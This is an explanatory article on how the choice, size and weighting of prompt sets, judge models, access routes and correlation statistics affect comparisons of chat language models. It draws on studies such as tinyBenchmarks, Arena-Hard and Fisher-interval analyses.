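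For chat models, a stable ranking is therefore plausible when one system is much stronger all round, but much less plausible when two good systems were trained differently. Salaudeen and Hardt also caution against extending their finding to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

### The case for hard prompts and equal shares

A set that copies the target use exactly can waste a lot of ratings. More than 1,000 of the LMArena prompts that Jung and colleagues studied were simple greetings, such as "hi there". For these, voters picked a winner 79% of the time although the answers often differed little, so the votes add mostly noise.

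Suppose half of all requests are so easy that people have no overall preference between the two systems' answers, and A leads by 0.10 on the other half. A's lead across all requests is then 0.05, and detecting it with 90% power takes about 1,050 decided comparisons. A set of only the harder requests would overstate A's overall lead by a factor of two, but would need only 263 decided comparisons to show with the same power that A is better.

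Easy evaluation sets also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite MNIST, an old machine learning benchmark on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Koyejo cites research from 2026 showing that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. One remedy is to give difficult items more weight. In one scheme that *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (2025) tests, a question counts for 2.0 if the model's answer and reasoning are both wrong, and for 0.1 if both are right. These weights are meant to spread the models' scores apart, so the resulting score is a poor measure of how often users will be satisfied.

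Leaving easy prompts out of an evaluation set assumes that they favour neither system. If system A answers simple questions with long lectures, people may prefer system B on those questions, and a set of only hard prompts won't show this. Developers can check by rating replies to a modest sample of easy prompts before leaving them out.

Equal shares are a reasonable choice when the developer knows nothing about the target use, because they minimize the half-sum in the bound for the worst case. In that case, all users want the task with the smallest share of the set, and the half-sum is 1 minus that share. With eight tasks, equal shares still give a worst-case half-sum of 0.875, so even a rough estimate of real use is likely to help more.

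The better argument for equal shares is that they give every task enough prompts for a separate result. A developer can report these results individually or combine them, and the weights w_k can reflect importance instead of frequency. A mistake in a letter to a court, for example, may matter more than a hundred dull birthday poems. The problem arises when someone treats an equal-share average, such as MT-Bench's, as an estimate of what typical users would prefer.

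### The chance of missing a task

Random sampling from real requests gives the right mix on average, but a small sample can miss rare tasks completely. If a task makes up a share w of requests, the chance that n random prompts include none of it is (1 − w)^n. Data analysis made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 data, so a random sample of 80 prompts has a 73% chance (0.996^80) of missing it, and a sample of 805 has a 4% chance.

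Even the larger set contains only about three data analysis requests on average, too few to compare systems on them. There are also many rare tasks. If 20 tasks each make up 0.4% of requests, a set of 805 requests has about a 56% chance of missing at least one of these tasks, and a set of 80 misses 14 or 15 on average.

Missing a single rare task hardly changes the overall result. If A's margin varies by up to 0.25 between tasks, leaving out a task that makes up 0.4% of use shifts the total by at most 0.001. The omission matters when the developer wants to draw conclusions about that task, when mistakes on it are serious, or when the missing tasks together make up a large share of use.

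### Stratified sampling and reweighting

*Stratified sampling* prevents these accidents. The developer sorts a log of requests by task, decides how many prompts to take from each task, and draws them at random. If those numbers are proportional to each task's share of use, this also removes the sampling error from chance differences in the mix. The gain in precision is often small. In the example with 7.6% technical requests, stratifying reduces the variance by less than 2%, because most of the variation comes from prompts and raters within each task. The main benefit is that every chosen task appears as often as planned.

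A rare task needs more prompts than its share of use would give it. The developer can then correct the mix by *reweighting*, which means computing each task's margin and averaging the margins with the use shares as weights. This is the same as multiplying each rating by w_k/v_k. For the set with 25% technical prompts, each technical rating is multiplied by about 0.30 and each of the others by about 1.23. The expected result is then the correct margin, 0.031 in favour of A.

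Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, since some ratings count for more than others. If ratings vary about equally within each task, the variance of the reweighted margin is proportional to

(1/n) × Σ w_k²/v_k

so n prompts are worth only

n_eff = n / Σ (w_k²/v_k)

prompts drawn in the right proportions. This is the *effective sample size*. In the MT-Bench example the sum is 1.16, and 80 prompts are worth 69. That is a small price for removing an error of 0.0435. Reweighting gives a smaller average squared error than the raw result with any set of more than about 21 prompts.

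Reweighting loses much more precision when a common task is too rare in the set. At the insurance office described earlier, emails made up 20% of the test but 80% of the real work. After reweighting, its 100 prompts are only as precise as 31 prompts sampled in the right proportions, because the 20 emails carry 80% of the weight. Oversampling a rare task loses little precision. A 250-prompt set can include ten data analysis prompts instead of the one that its share would suggest, and still be as precise as about 242 prompts.

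Reweighting also depends on the use shares, which differ between records. If the developer's estimates of the shares are wrong, the same error formula applies, with the estimated shares in place of v_k. Calculating the share at which the better model changes is often useful. In the example, A's margin is 0.05 − 0.25s, where s is the technical share, so A is the better choice for any share below 20%. A company that is sure less than 20% of its customers' requests are technical doesn't need an exact figure.

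More elaborate methods reweight individual prompts instead of whole tasks. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates how strong each model is on a given prompt, then averages the predicted win rates over any collection of prompts, such as a company's chat history. This can rank models for a use that nobody has rated directly, but it relies on the predictions being accurate for that use.

In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned item weights from preferences between models. Using 4,576 language models and six benchmarks, they found that the weights could successfully rank models left out of the fitting. The basic method needs many models and many questions. An experiment with ideally chosen models suggests that 20 might be enough, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which 20 to choose. With 80 prompts and half a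 dozen systems, there are far more weights than systems to learn them from, so many different weightings would fit equally well.

### The number of tasks as a limit of its own

The calculations so far assume a known list of tasks. Often, though, a developer picks a few tasks and wants to generalise to many others. The tasks are then a sample too, and their number limits precision in the same way as the number of prompts. If A's margin has a variance of ω² between tasks, and the set has T equally weighted tasks drawn at random, the variance of the win rate becomes

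ω²/T + τ²/P + σ²/(PR)

The last two terms are the earlier formula for P prompts with R ratings each, except that τ² now covers only differences between prompts within a task. Adding prompts or ratings doesn't reduce the first term.

Suppose margins vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With eight tasks, the standard error of the overall margin is 3.5 points even with unlimited prompts and raters, so the study can't reliably detect a margin much below 11.5 points. For evenly matched systems with one rating per prompt, spreading 805 prompts over 40 tasks instead of eight reduces the standard error from 3.9 points to 2.3. With 80 prompts, the same change reduces it only from 6.5 points to 5.7, because the small number of prompts is still the main source of error.

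In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They analysed about 30,000 test runs from nine benchmarks of tasks such as web browsing, programming and customer service. They define reliability as the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. For a fixed number of test items, they project a reliability of 0.44 if all the items come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they are spread over nine.

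Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 items from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71. The projection comes from a statistical model of pass-or-fail results, and the benchmarks differ in more than the kind of task, so the figures don't transfer directly to human ratings of chat answers. Hardy and colleagues also assume that each added benchmark is about as informative as the others, but a developer gains nothing by adding tasks on which all systems do equally well.

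Their results also show that factors other than the tasks can limit reliability. On a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited items would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The limiting factor was the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, because different scaffolds favoured different models and the benchmark had only two scaffolds. Chat evaluations have similar fixed conditions, such as the hidden instruction given to each model.

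A developer can roughly check whether a set has enough tasks by splitting them at random into two halves and comparing the model rankings from each. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 datasets for machine learning on tables, uses this logic. A ranking from one sample of datasets is expected to be closer to the ranking over the whole population than to a ranking from another sample of the same size, so agreement between samples is a cautious estimate of agreement with the population. The method assumes that the tasks are a random sample. If a set contains no translation tasks, its two halves can agree perfectly, but that agreement is not evidence of how the models rank on translation.

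### What reweighting can't repair

No weight can make up for a task with no prompts, because computing w_k/v_k would mean dividing by zero. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, because every benchmark is finite and tied to a context. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

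A developer can still put bounds on this error. In the Claude data that Miller and Tang used, the 500 most common tasks covered just under 80% of prompts. Suppose a set covers 80% of its target use and A leads by 0.05 on that part, which contributes 0.04 to the overall margin. If nothing is known about the other 20%, A's margin there could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, so the overall margin lies between −0.06 and 0.14. If the developer can justify assuming that neither system leads by more than 0.20 on the missing tasks, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.08. That justification has to come from other evidence, because the ratings don't cover those tasks.

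Reweighting also fails when the prompts within a task are unlike the ones users send. About two thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT data asked for changes to a text the user supplied. Suppose 24% of a set's prompts are writing prompts, which is the right share, but all of them ask for new texts. If A leads by 0.10 on new texts and B leads by 0.10 on edits, the set shows A ahead by 0.10 on writing, when B is really ahead by about 0.033. This adds an error of 0.032 to the overall margin, even though the task mix is correct. Splitting writing into two tasks would reveal the gap, but the developer would then need to write some editing prompts.

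Even real users can send unusual prompts. In the LMArena data, variations of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" appeared 205 times, because people use the question to test models. If a developer gives extra weight to a small category that contains many such prompts, those prompts will affect the score more, as will the ordinary ones. Finer categories would separate the two kinds, but each would have fewer prompts and a noisier result. With a few hundred prompts, a developer can correct for only a few broad differences and has to read the prompts to find the rest.

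## Experiments that shrink or exchange the prompt set

Formulas can only predict how much a different prompt set might change a result. Researchers have also tested this by giving the same systems fewer, different or reworded prompts and checking whether the ranking changed. In most of these experiments, they judge a new set by how well it reproduces the results of a larger benchmark, so even a set that reproduces them perfectly is no better evidence about users than that benchmark.

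### Picking 100 items out of thousands

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, tried to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from about 100 of its items. They tested this on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts.

The selection of items starts from the results of models that have already taken the whole benchmark. In the simpler method, each item gets a list with a 1 for every model that answered it correctly and a 0 for every model that didn't. An algorithm groups items with similar lists into 100 clusters and picks the item closest to the centre of each. A new model answers only those 100 items, and each counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. If a cluster contains 300 of the 14,000 questions, its chosen question makes up 300/14,000 of the score.

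This works only if new models get the same items right and wrong together as the old ones did. The estimates got worse for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. Polo and colleagues therefore also used item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing that describe each question by its difficulty and by the abilities it requires. The probability that model l answers item i correctly is

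p = 1/(1 + exp(−α_i·θ_l + β_i))

Here θ_l lists the model's abilities, α_i is how much the item depends on each of them, and β_i is the item's difficulty. The method clusters items with similar values of α and β. It then estimates the new model's abilities from its 100 answers, predicts its answers to all the other items, and combines this prediction with the weighted score. (For AlpacaEval, a cutoff turns the judge's graded preferences into wins and losses.)

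With 100 items per dataset, the best estimates were within about two percentage points of the full score on average, even for models newer than those used to choose the items. For a model with 60% accuracy, an estimate from 100 random items would be off by about four points on average. Halving the error normally takes four times as many items, so 100 well-chosen items estimate the score about as accurately as 400 random ones.

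An average error of two points is still large for comparing similar models. If the errors for two models are independent and roughly normal, a model that is three points better will score below the other about one time in five.

The method also needs many earlier results. For AlpacaEval, it used about 60,000 verdicts, covering about 75 systems' answers to all 805 prompts. People would need about 3,000 hours to supply these at three minutes per rating, the time Lyu and colleagues reported for HREF. A developer can therefore realistically shrink a set this way only with a judge model's verdicts, and the 100 prompts will then reproduce that judge's scores, including any preference for long answers. Polo and colleagues also recommend updating the chosen items regularly, since rapid improvement in models could make the estimates less accurate.

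### The smallest gap that a subset can resolve

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well several such methods rank pairs of models. They used stored results for several hundred models. In each of 50 trials, they used the results of 300 models to choose a subset of the benchmark, then compared 50 other models on that subset. They sorted the pairs by the gap in accuracy on the full benchmark and calculated how often the model that was better on the full benchmark also scored higher on the subset.

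Their measure, the *minimum detectable accuracy difference*, is the smallest gap at which the subset gets the order right at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it came out as follows, in percentage points:

| How the items were chosen | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Anchor Points is an older clustering method that groups questions by how confident models are in the right answer. It did best with very few items, but ten MMLU-Pro items couldn't distinguish models less than 3.5 points apart. At about 250 items, random selection did about as well as careful selection and could distinguish models around two points apart. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Almost half of its clusters then contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half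 of all the questions, so a few selected items had to represent many others.

Ordering two systems correctly 80% of the time is a modest standard. A random sample meets it when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, whereas a significance test at the 5% level with 80% power requires a gap of 2.8. If people prefer one system in 60% of comparisons (a preference margin of 0.10, measured from one half), about 18 decided comparisons are enough to put it ahead 80% of the time, but the significance test requires 196 for the same power. With 18 comparisons, a developer would usually pick the better system but couldn't tell whether a particular result had favored the worse one.

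Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 instruction-tuned models, all with eight billion parameters. With 25 items, no method could resolve gaps below five points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. They describe these comparisons as unlikely to be preserved, though the subset didn't necessarily reverse them. A pair four points apart might still come out in the right order three times in four, which is better than chance but below the 80% standard. With 1,000 items, most methods could resolve gaps only down to two points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

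Small subsets are better at finding the best model than at ordering the rest. With 25 items, a subset could distinguish the top model from two thirds of the others, but a mid-ranked model from only one third. A short test that identifies the best model may therefore not be able to choose between two average ones.

A rank correlation can hide these differences. With ten items, Anchor Points had a rank correlation with the full ranking of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Yet the smallest gap it could resolve was about six points on both. The models' accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so BIG-Bench Hard had more pairs of models that were easy to rank.

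All these figures concern agreement with the full benchmark. A developer who wants to know about users has to add the error in the benchmark itself, and the two errors can build up. If a subset's ranking correlates with the full benchmark's at r, and the benchmark's ranking correlates with users' preferences at s, the correlation between the subset and the users can be as low as

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

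When r and s are both 0.9, the lowest possible correlation is 0.62. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the correlation will be about 0.81. So a developer can't learn how well a short test predicts users' preferences by gathering more evidence that it matches the full test. The developer needs to compare the short test's results with those preferences.

### Choosing which answers people rate

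Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of human ratings needed. In yearly machine translation competitions, people can't rate every translation, so the organisers often pick a random part of the test for them to rate. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, looked for a better way to choose, using ratings for nine language pairs from the 2023 competition. They first scored all the translations with an automatic metric, then used those scores, or the translations themselves, to decide which items people should rate.

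They tried several rules for choosing items. One picks those on which the metric's scores differ most between systems. Another picks those on which the metric ranks the systems in much the same order as it does overall. A third picks those on which the systems' translations differ most from one another, without using the metric.

In the study, which appeared in December 2025, the best rule was to choose items that match the metric's overall ranking. It needed 71% as many items as random choice to rank the systems equally well. The figure was also 71% in a second experiment, with 17 summarisation systems and 100 texts. If 100 random items are enough, about 71 chosen ones will do, but neither group necessarily gives the same ranking as the full test. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which is that about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of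 it.

Picking the items that looked hardest saved less on the translations, needing 85% as many items as random choice. When the researchers predicted difficulty from the source text alone, before any system had translated it, they needed 107% as many. Hard items also tended to take raters longer. Choosing by the predicted variety of the translations needed 79% as many items as random choice, which is useful for organisers who must select texts before they know which systems will enter.

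The savings depend on the metric. Older metrics that count matching words or characters did no better than random choice. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that if a metric misses some kind of error, it may never select the items that contain it, so the raters would not see them.

Whether the savings would be similar for chat models is an open question. Correct translations of a sentence have the same meaning, but two good poems about tacos may have almost nothing in common. A rule that picks prompts with varied answers could therefore fill a chat evaluation with requests for poems and brainstorming. A developer can prevent this with stratified sampling, applying the rule within each kind of task. Zouhar and colleagues did something similar with kinds of text, such as news and social media, and their rules still beat random choice.

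In an earlier study of general-purpose language models, *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ordered prompts so that raters would see the most different pairs of answers first. They measured the difference from the probabilities each model gave to the words in its own answer. The prompts came from five datasets, 100 from each, and covered casual conversation, common-sense questions and reading tasks.

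The gains varied widely between pairs of models. For two sizes of Flan-T5, an early instruction-tuned model, the top fifth of the prompts had 54% fewer ties than a random fifth. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. When Boubdir and colleagues compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the top fifth had slightly more ties than a random fifth. They expected smaller gains for unrelated models, because raters have less trouble telling them apart.

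They also report that the ordering identified the better model after 20% to 30% of the ratings, while a random order sometimes pointed to the wrong one. For the two Dolly models, it isn't clear that there was a better model to identify. Their final Elo ratings were 1,403 and 1,397, a difference that corresponds to a win rate of 50.8% for the higher-rated model.

Fewer ties also don't make the result more accurate. If two systems tie on 80 of 100 prompts and A wins 15 of the other 20, A's win rate is 55% over the whole set, counting each tie as half a win, but 75% on those 20. A developer deciding whether to pay more for A needs to know that users would often not care which system they got, and the ties show this. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method over-represents prompts on which the models differ. They intend it for deciding which prompts to evaluate first within a budget, rather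 than for excluding prompts, but a developer whose budget runs out after 20 prompts has still excluded the other 80.

### AlpacaEval's prompts against Arena-Hard's

Replacing the whole prompt set is a more demanding test than shrinking it. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that a language model filtered from Chatbot Arena, agreed more closely with people than AlpacaEval did, according to its developers, who credited the prompts. However, they had also changed the rating. Their judge chose from five verdicts, from much worse to much better, while AlpacaEval's judge chose between two answers. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of the prompts and the rating by changing one part at a time.

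They ranked 18 systems, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to much weaker open models, and used Chatbot Arena's July 2024 ranking as the human standard. Twelve language models served as judges. In the setup shown in the table, each judge picked the better of two answers for every pair of systems, and a standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turned these choices into a ranking. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's ranking and Arena's.

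| Judge model | AlpacaEval, 805 prompts | Arena-Hard, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
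| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

All twelve judges agreed more closely with Arena on the Arena-Hard prompts, although there were fewer of them. For the three best judges, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.06, which could be chance with just 18 systems. The twelve results also aren't independent, because every judge rated the same systems' answers to the same prompts.

Gao and colleagues' own figures show that Arena-Hard's prompts did not always give a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's, although they write that they did. When the judges scored one answer at a time and the researchers converted those scores into pairwise wins, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard. Qwen 2.5 72B's was 0.81 on AlpacaEval and 0.67 on Arena-Hard. Which prompt set gives the higher correlation can therefore depend on how the judge rates the answers.

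The form of the rating sometimes mattered more than the prompts. On AlpacaEval, asking GPT-4o for one of five verdicts instead of a simple choice lowered its correlation from 0.88 to 0.66. Keeping the simple choice but switching to Arena-Hard's prompts raised the 0.88 by only 0.06. On Arena-Hard, using five verdicts lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.02, and the highest correlation in the study, 0.96, came from averaging GPT-4o's scores for single answers. Arena-Hard's prompts therefore deserve some of the credit its developers gave them, but its five-verdict scale probably doesn't deserve any.

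Arena-Hard is likely to agree with Arena because its prompts came from Arena's users. Its higher correlation with Arena is good evidence that it represents those users' preferences better than AlpacaEval does. It is much weaker evidence about the preferences of employees at an insurance office, who may never send the kind of difficult technical request common in Arena-Hard.

Gao and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed number of verdicts between prompts and comparisons. Comparing all 18 systems with one another in both orders takes 306 verdicts per prompt, or 153,000 for Arena-Hard. Scoring each answer once takes 9,000. With 9,000 pairwise verdicts, a developer could use all 500 prompts and make 18 comparisons on each, or make all 306 comparisons on just 29 prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew samples across this range and found that using fewer prompts with more comparisons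 on each made the correlation with Arena lower and less certain, which matches the theory for human ratings.

Comparing every system with one fixed baseline also reduces the number of verdicts needed. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the best judges did nearly as well as in the full comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation on Arena-Hard, for example, was 0.93 instead of 0.94. But for most of the strong judges, a stronger baseline gave a less accurate ranking. This may be because losing to a baseline that beats nearly every system does little to show which of the losing systems is better.

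### What happens when the systems are close

The correlations above 0.9 depend on the wide range of systems. To test the rankings among closer competitors, Gao and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs whose Arena ratings differed by less than a set amount. They left out pairs with overlapping Arena confidence intervals so that the human ranking was reasonably clear. Agreement fell sharply for almost all judges. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was about 0.75 over all pairs and dropped by about 0.25 when the pairs were at most about 40 rating points apart. If the drop started from 0.75, the share of pairs in the right order fell from seven in eight to three in four.

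A gap of 40 points corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. If GPT-4o had the same preferences on AlpacaEval's prompts as voters have on Arena, 805 decided comparisons would put such a pair in the wrong order less than 0.1% of the time. Sampling error misorders the closest pairs more often, but much of the drop probably comes from differences between the two sets of prompts or between the judge and the voters. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reduce that part of the drop.

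The choice of prompts had less effect on which judges ranked highest. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B took the top three places on both sets. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 72B, which moved from eighth to fourth. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings of judges, but the correlation calculated from the ranks they list is about 0.90.

### The same questions in other people's words

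A prompt set can have the right tasks but the wrong wording, for instance because its prompts are more formal than what chat users write. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 invented people, created by combining 100 short character descriptions with twelve attributes such as "teenager", "Spanish native speaker" or "college-graduate". A language model then checked that each rewritten text still contained what was needed to answer the question. Ten models answered the rewritten questions from three tests, on reading, common sense and programming for data analysis.

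Wording clearly affected accuracy. Qwen 3 32B scored 78% on the common-sense questions in the most favourable styles and 73% in the least favourable. On the programming tasks, it scored 18% and 12% respectively. Models did better with academic, technical language and worse with simple sentences and words that express doubt. Of the 14 invented people whose style most consistently led to poor results, nine were described as "less than high school-educated".

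The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, however. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of ability among the models they chose. They also simulated a crowded programming leaderboard and found that a model could fall 19 places or rise 14. But the simulation changed one model's score and held the others fixed. In the real experiment, a style that was hard for one model on the reading test was often hard for the rest, with a correlation between models of 0.84. When all the scores fall together, the ranking changes much less, so the simulated figures are probably far too high for that kind of test. On the common-sense test, the correlation was only 0.07 because different styles suited different models, although the effects were also smaller.

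The rewritten questions are language models' imitations of how an elderly or less educated person writes, and Truong and colleagues say they don't represent how those groups really write. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that prompts written by a few researchers overstate performance. To measure how large the difference is for actual customers, a developer would need prompts those customers wrote. The tests also had known answers, so the results don't show whether wording changes which of two systems people prefer.

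### The chat product and the programming interface

Researchers usually collect answers through an API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model. Most users type into a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied only the means of access, sending identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface.

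Testing a chat website is slow, and the researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. They therefore replaced six standard benchmarks, with 28,659 items in total, with an existing selection of 858 items, and added samples from three tests of social bias, factual knowledge and the tendency to side with the user. They asked each system every question five times by each route, always in a new chat with memory and other personal settings turned off. They submitted the question by both routes within seconds of each other, in case the company updated the model.

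Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent. The two routes also ranked the systems differently, with a mean rank correlation of only 0.52 over the nine tests. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead on the website, by 89.0% to 88.3%.

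The correlations averaged 0.52 but varied widely between tests. The correlation was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. Neighbouring systems on MMLU were less than one point apart on average, so ordinary variation between repeated answers could have changed some of the rankings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues don't report how well two rounds of API testing would have agreed, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the route.

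The researchers tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy between the websites and the API. Changing the randomness of the answers or the amount of reasoning didn't close the gap either. The researchers couldn't confirm that a website and an API with the same model name were running the same version, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

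Their questions were standard test items, most of which had right answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for prompts that ask for letters or advice. But a developer who wants to know which chat product people will prefer can avoid the problem by collecting answers from the products themselves. If raters see only answers from the API, their ratings apply to a system that most of those people don't use, even if the prompts are perfectly representative.

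## Studies that compare automatic scores with human ratings

Developers who use a benchmark or a judge model instead of human raters often justify the choice with a study of how well the automatic scores correlate with human ratings. Even with thousands of ratings, such a study can be weak evidence that the automatic score would rank new systems as people do, because the correlation may be calculated across only a few systems.

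### Two levels of correlation

Suppose N systems answer the same M prompts. Let x_ij be the automatic score of system i's answer to prompt j, and z_ij the human rating of the same answer. Averaging over the prompts gives each system one automatic score, X_i, and one human score, Z_i. The system-level correlation is the correlation between these two lists:

r_sys = corr(X_1…X_N, Z_1…Z_N)

The instance-level correlation takes one prompt at a time, correlates the scores of the N answers to it, and averages the results over all prompts:

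r_inst = (1/M) Σ_j corr(x_1j…x_Nj, z_1j…z_Nj)

In both formulas, corr is usually Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

corr(X, Z) = Σ(X_i − mean X)(Z_i − mean Z) / √(Σ(X_i − mean X)² × Σ(Z_i − mean Z)²)

Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks, and Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings. Researchers still use both levels. For example, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses them to check an automatic metric for models that fill in the missing part of a story.

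The sample size for the correlation r_sys is N, the number of systems. If four systems answer 10,000 prompts, r_sys is still calculated from four points. More prompts and raters make each point more accurate, but increasing the sample size requires more systems.

Some studies test only one system and correlate automatic scores with human ratings across its answers to different prompts. A metric can do well on that test by giving high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between systems. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), which tests metrics for systems that look up documents before answering, lists this as a limitation of its own method and of several other recent studies. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt, as in r_inst, removes much of the effect of prompt difficulty.

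### The Fisher interval

The standard confidence interval for a correlation uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that errors become roughly normal. The 95% limits are

tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × c/√(n − b))

where n is the number of systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the constants: b is 3 and c is 1 for Pearson, b is 3 and c is √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman, and b is 4 and c is √0.437 for Kendall.

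Suppose a study of four systems finds a Pearson correlation of 0.90. Fisher's transformation gives arctanh(0.90) = 1.472, with a standard error of 1/√(4 − 3) = 1. The 95% confidence limits on this scale are −0.488 and 3.432, which correspond to correlations of −0.45 and 0.998. The true correlation between the automatic score and human ratings could therefore be anywhere from moderately negative to almost perfect.

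With a Spearman correlation of 0.95 over 18 systems, the transformed value is 1.832 and the standard error is 1.205/√15 = 0.311. The interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.985. Gao and colleagues also had 18 systems, and many of the differences between their judge models would fit comfortably inside such an interval. (Two judges that rate the same systems share some of this uncertainty, so the difference between them can be more precise than either correlation.)

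With only four systems, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in twenty such studies would find 0.90 or more. With three systems, the usual formula for a correlation's confidence interval divides by zero and gives no interval. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares automatic metrics with human ratings of three systems per language. The metrics ranked the systems exactly as people did for Fongbe and swapped two of them for Hausa, which gives Spearman correlations of 1.0 and 0.5. A random order of three systems reaches at least 0.5 half the time and 1.0 one time in six. The paper includes a warning that its figures show rank agreement and not a statistical relationship.

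The Fisher interval also assumes that the systems are independent draws from a population and that their scores are normally distributed. Several versions of one model are unlikely to be independent draws, so the interval may be too narrow for a developer who wants to judge unrelated models.

### Resampling systems, prompts or both

A *bootstrap* interval does not assume normality. The researcher draws many samples from the existing data, each the same size as the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation for each sample. The middle 95% of these correlations form the interval.

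The data of a correlation study form a table with a row for each system and a column for each prompt, so a researcher who computes a confidence interval by resampling must choose whether to resample prompts, systems or both. Resampling prompts estimates how much the correlation would change if the same systems answered other prompts, while resampling systems estimates how much it would change if other systems answered the same prompts. A developer who plans to use a judge model on new systems and new prompts needs an interval that accounts for both kinds of change.

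Deutsch and colleagues tested these options on three collections of human-rated summaries. The first, from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), has 58 systems and 48 inputs, each a set of documents to summarise. The other two, SummEval and REALSumm, use news articles, with 16 and 25 systems respectively and 100 articles each. The researchers split the systems and the inputs at random into two halves. They calculated a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other, which had different systems and different inputs. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the share of successes for the system-level Pearson correlation of QAEval, a metric that checks a summary by asking questions about its content:

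| Method | TAC 2008 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap, inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

A 95% interval is meant to contain the true correlation, but the other half supplies only an estimate of it, with its own error. If the two halves are equally noisy, the difference between their correlations has a standard deviation √2 times that of either, so a correct 95% interval should contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that resampling both is best because its results are closest to 95%. Measured against 83%, however, resampling both is about right for TAC and too cautious for the other two collections, where the Fisher interval does well.

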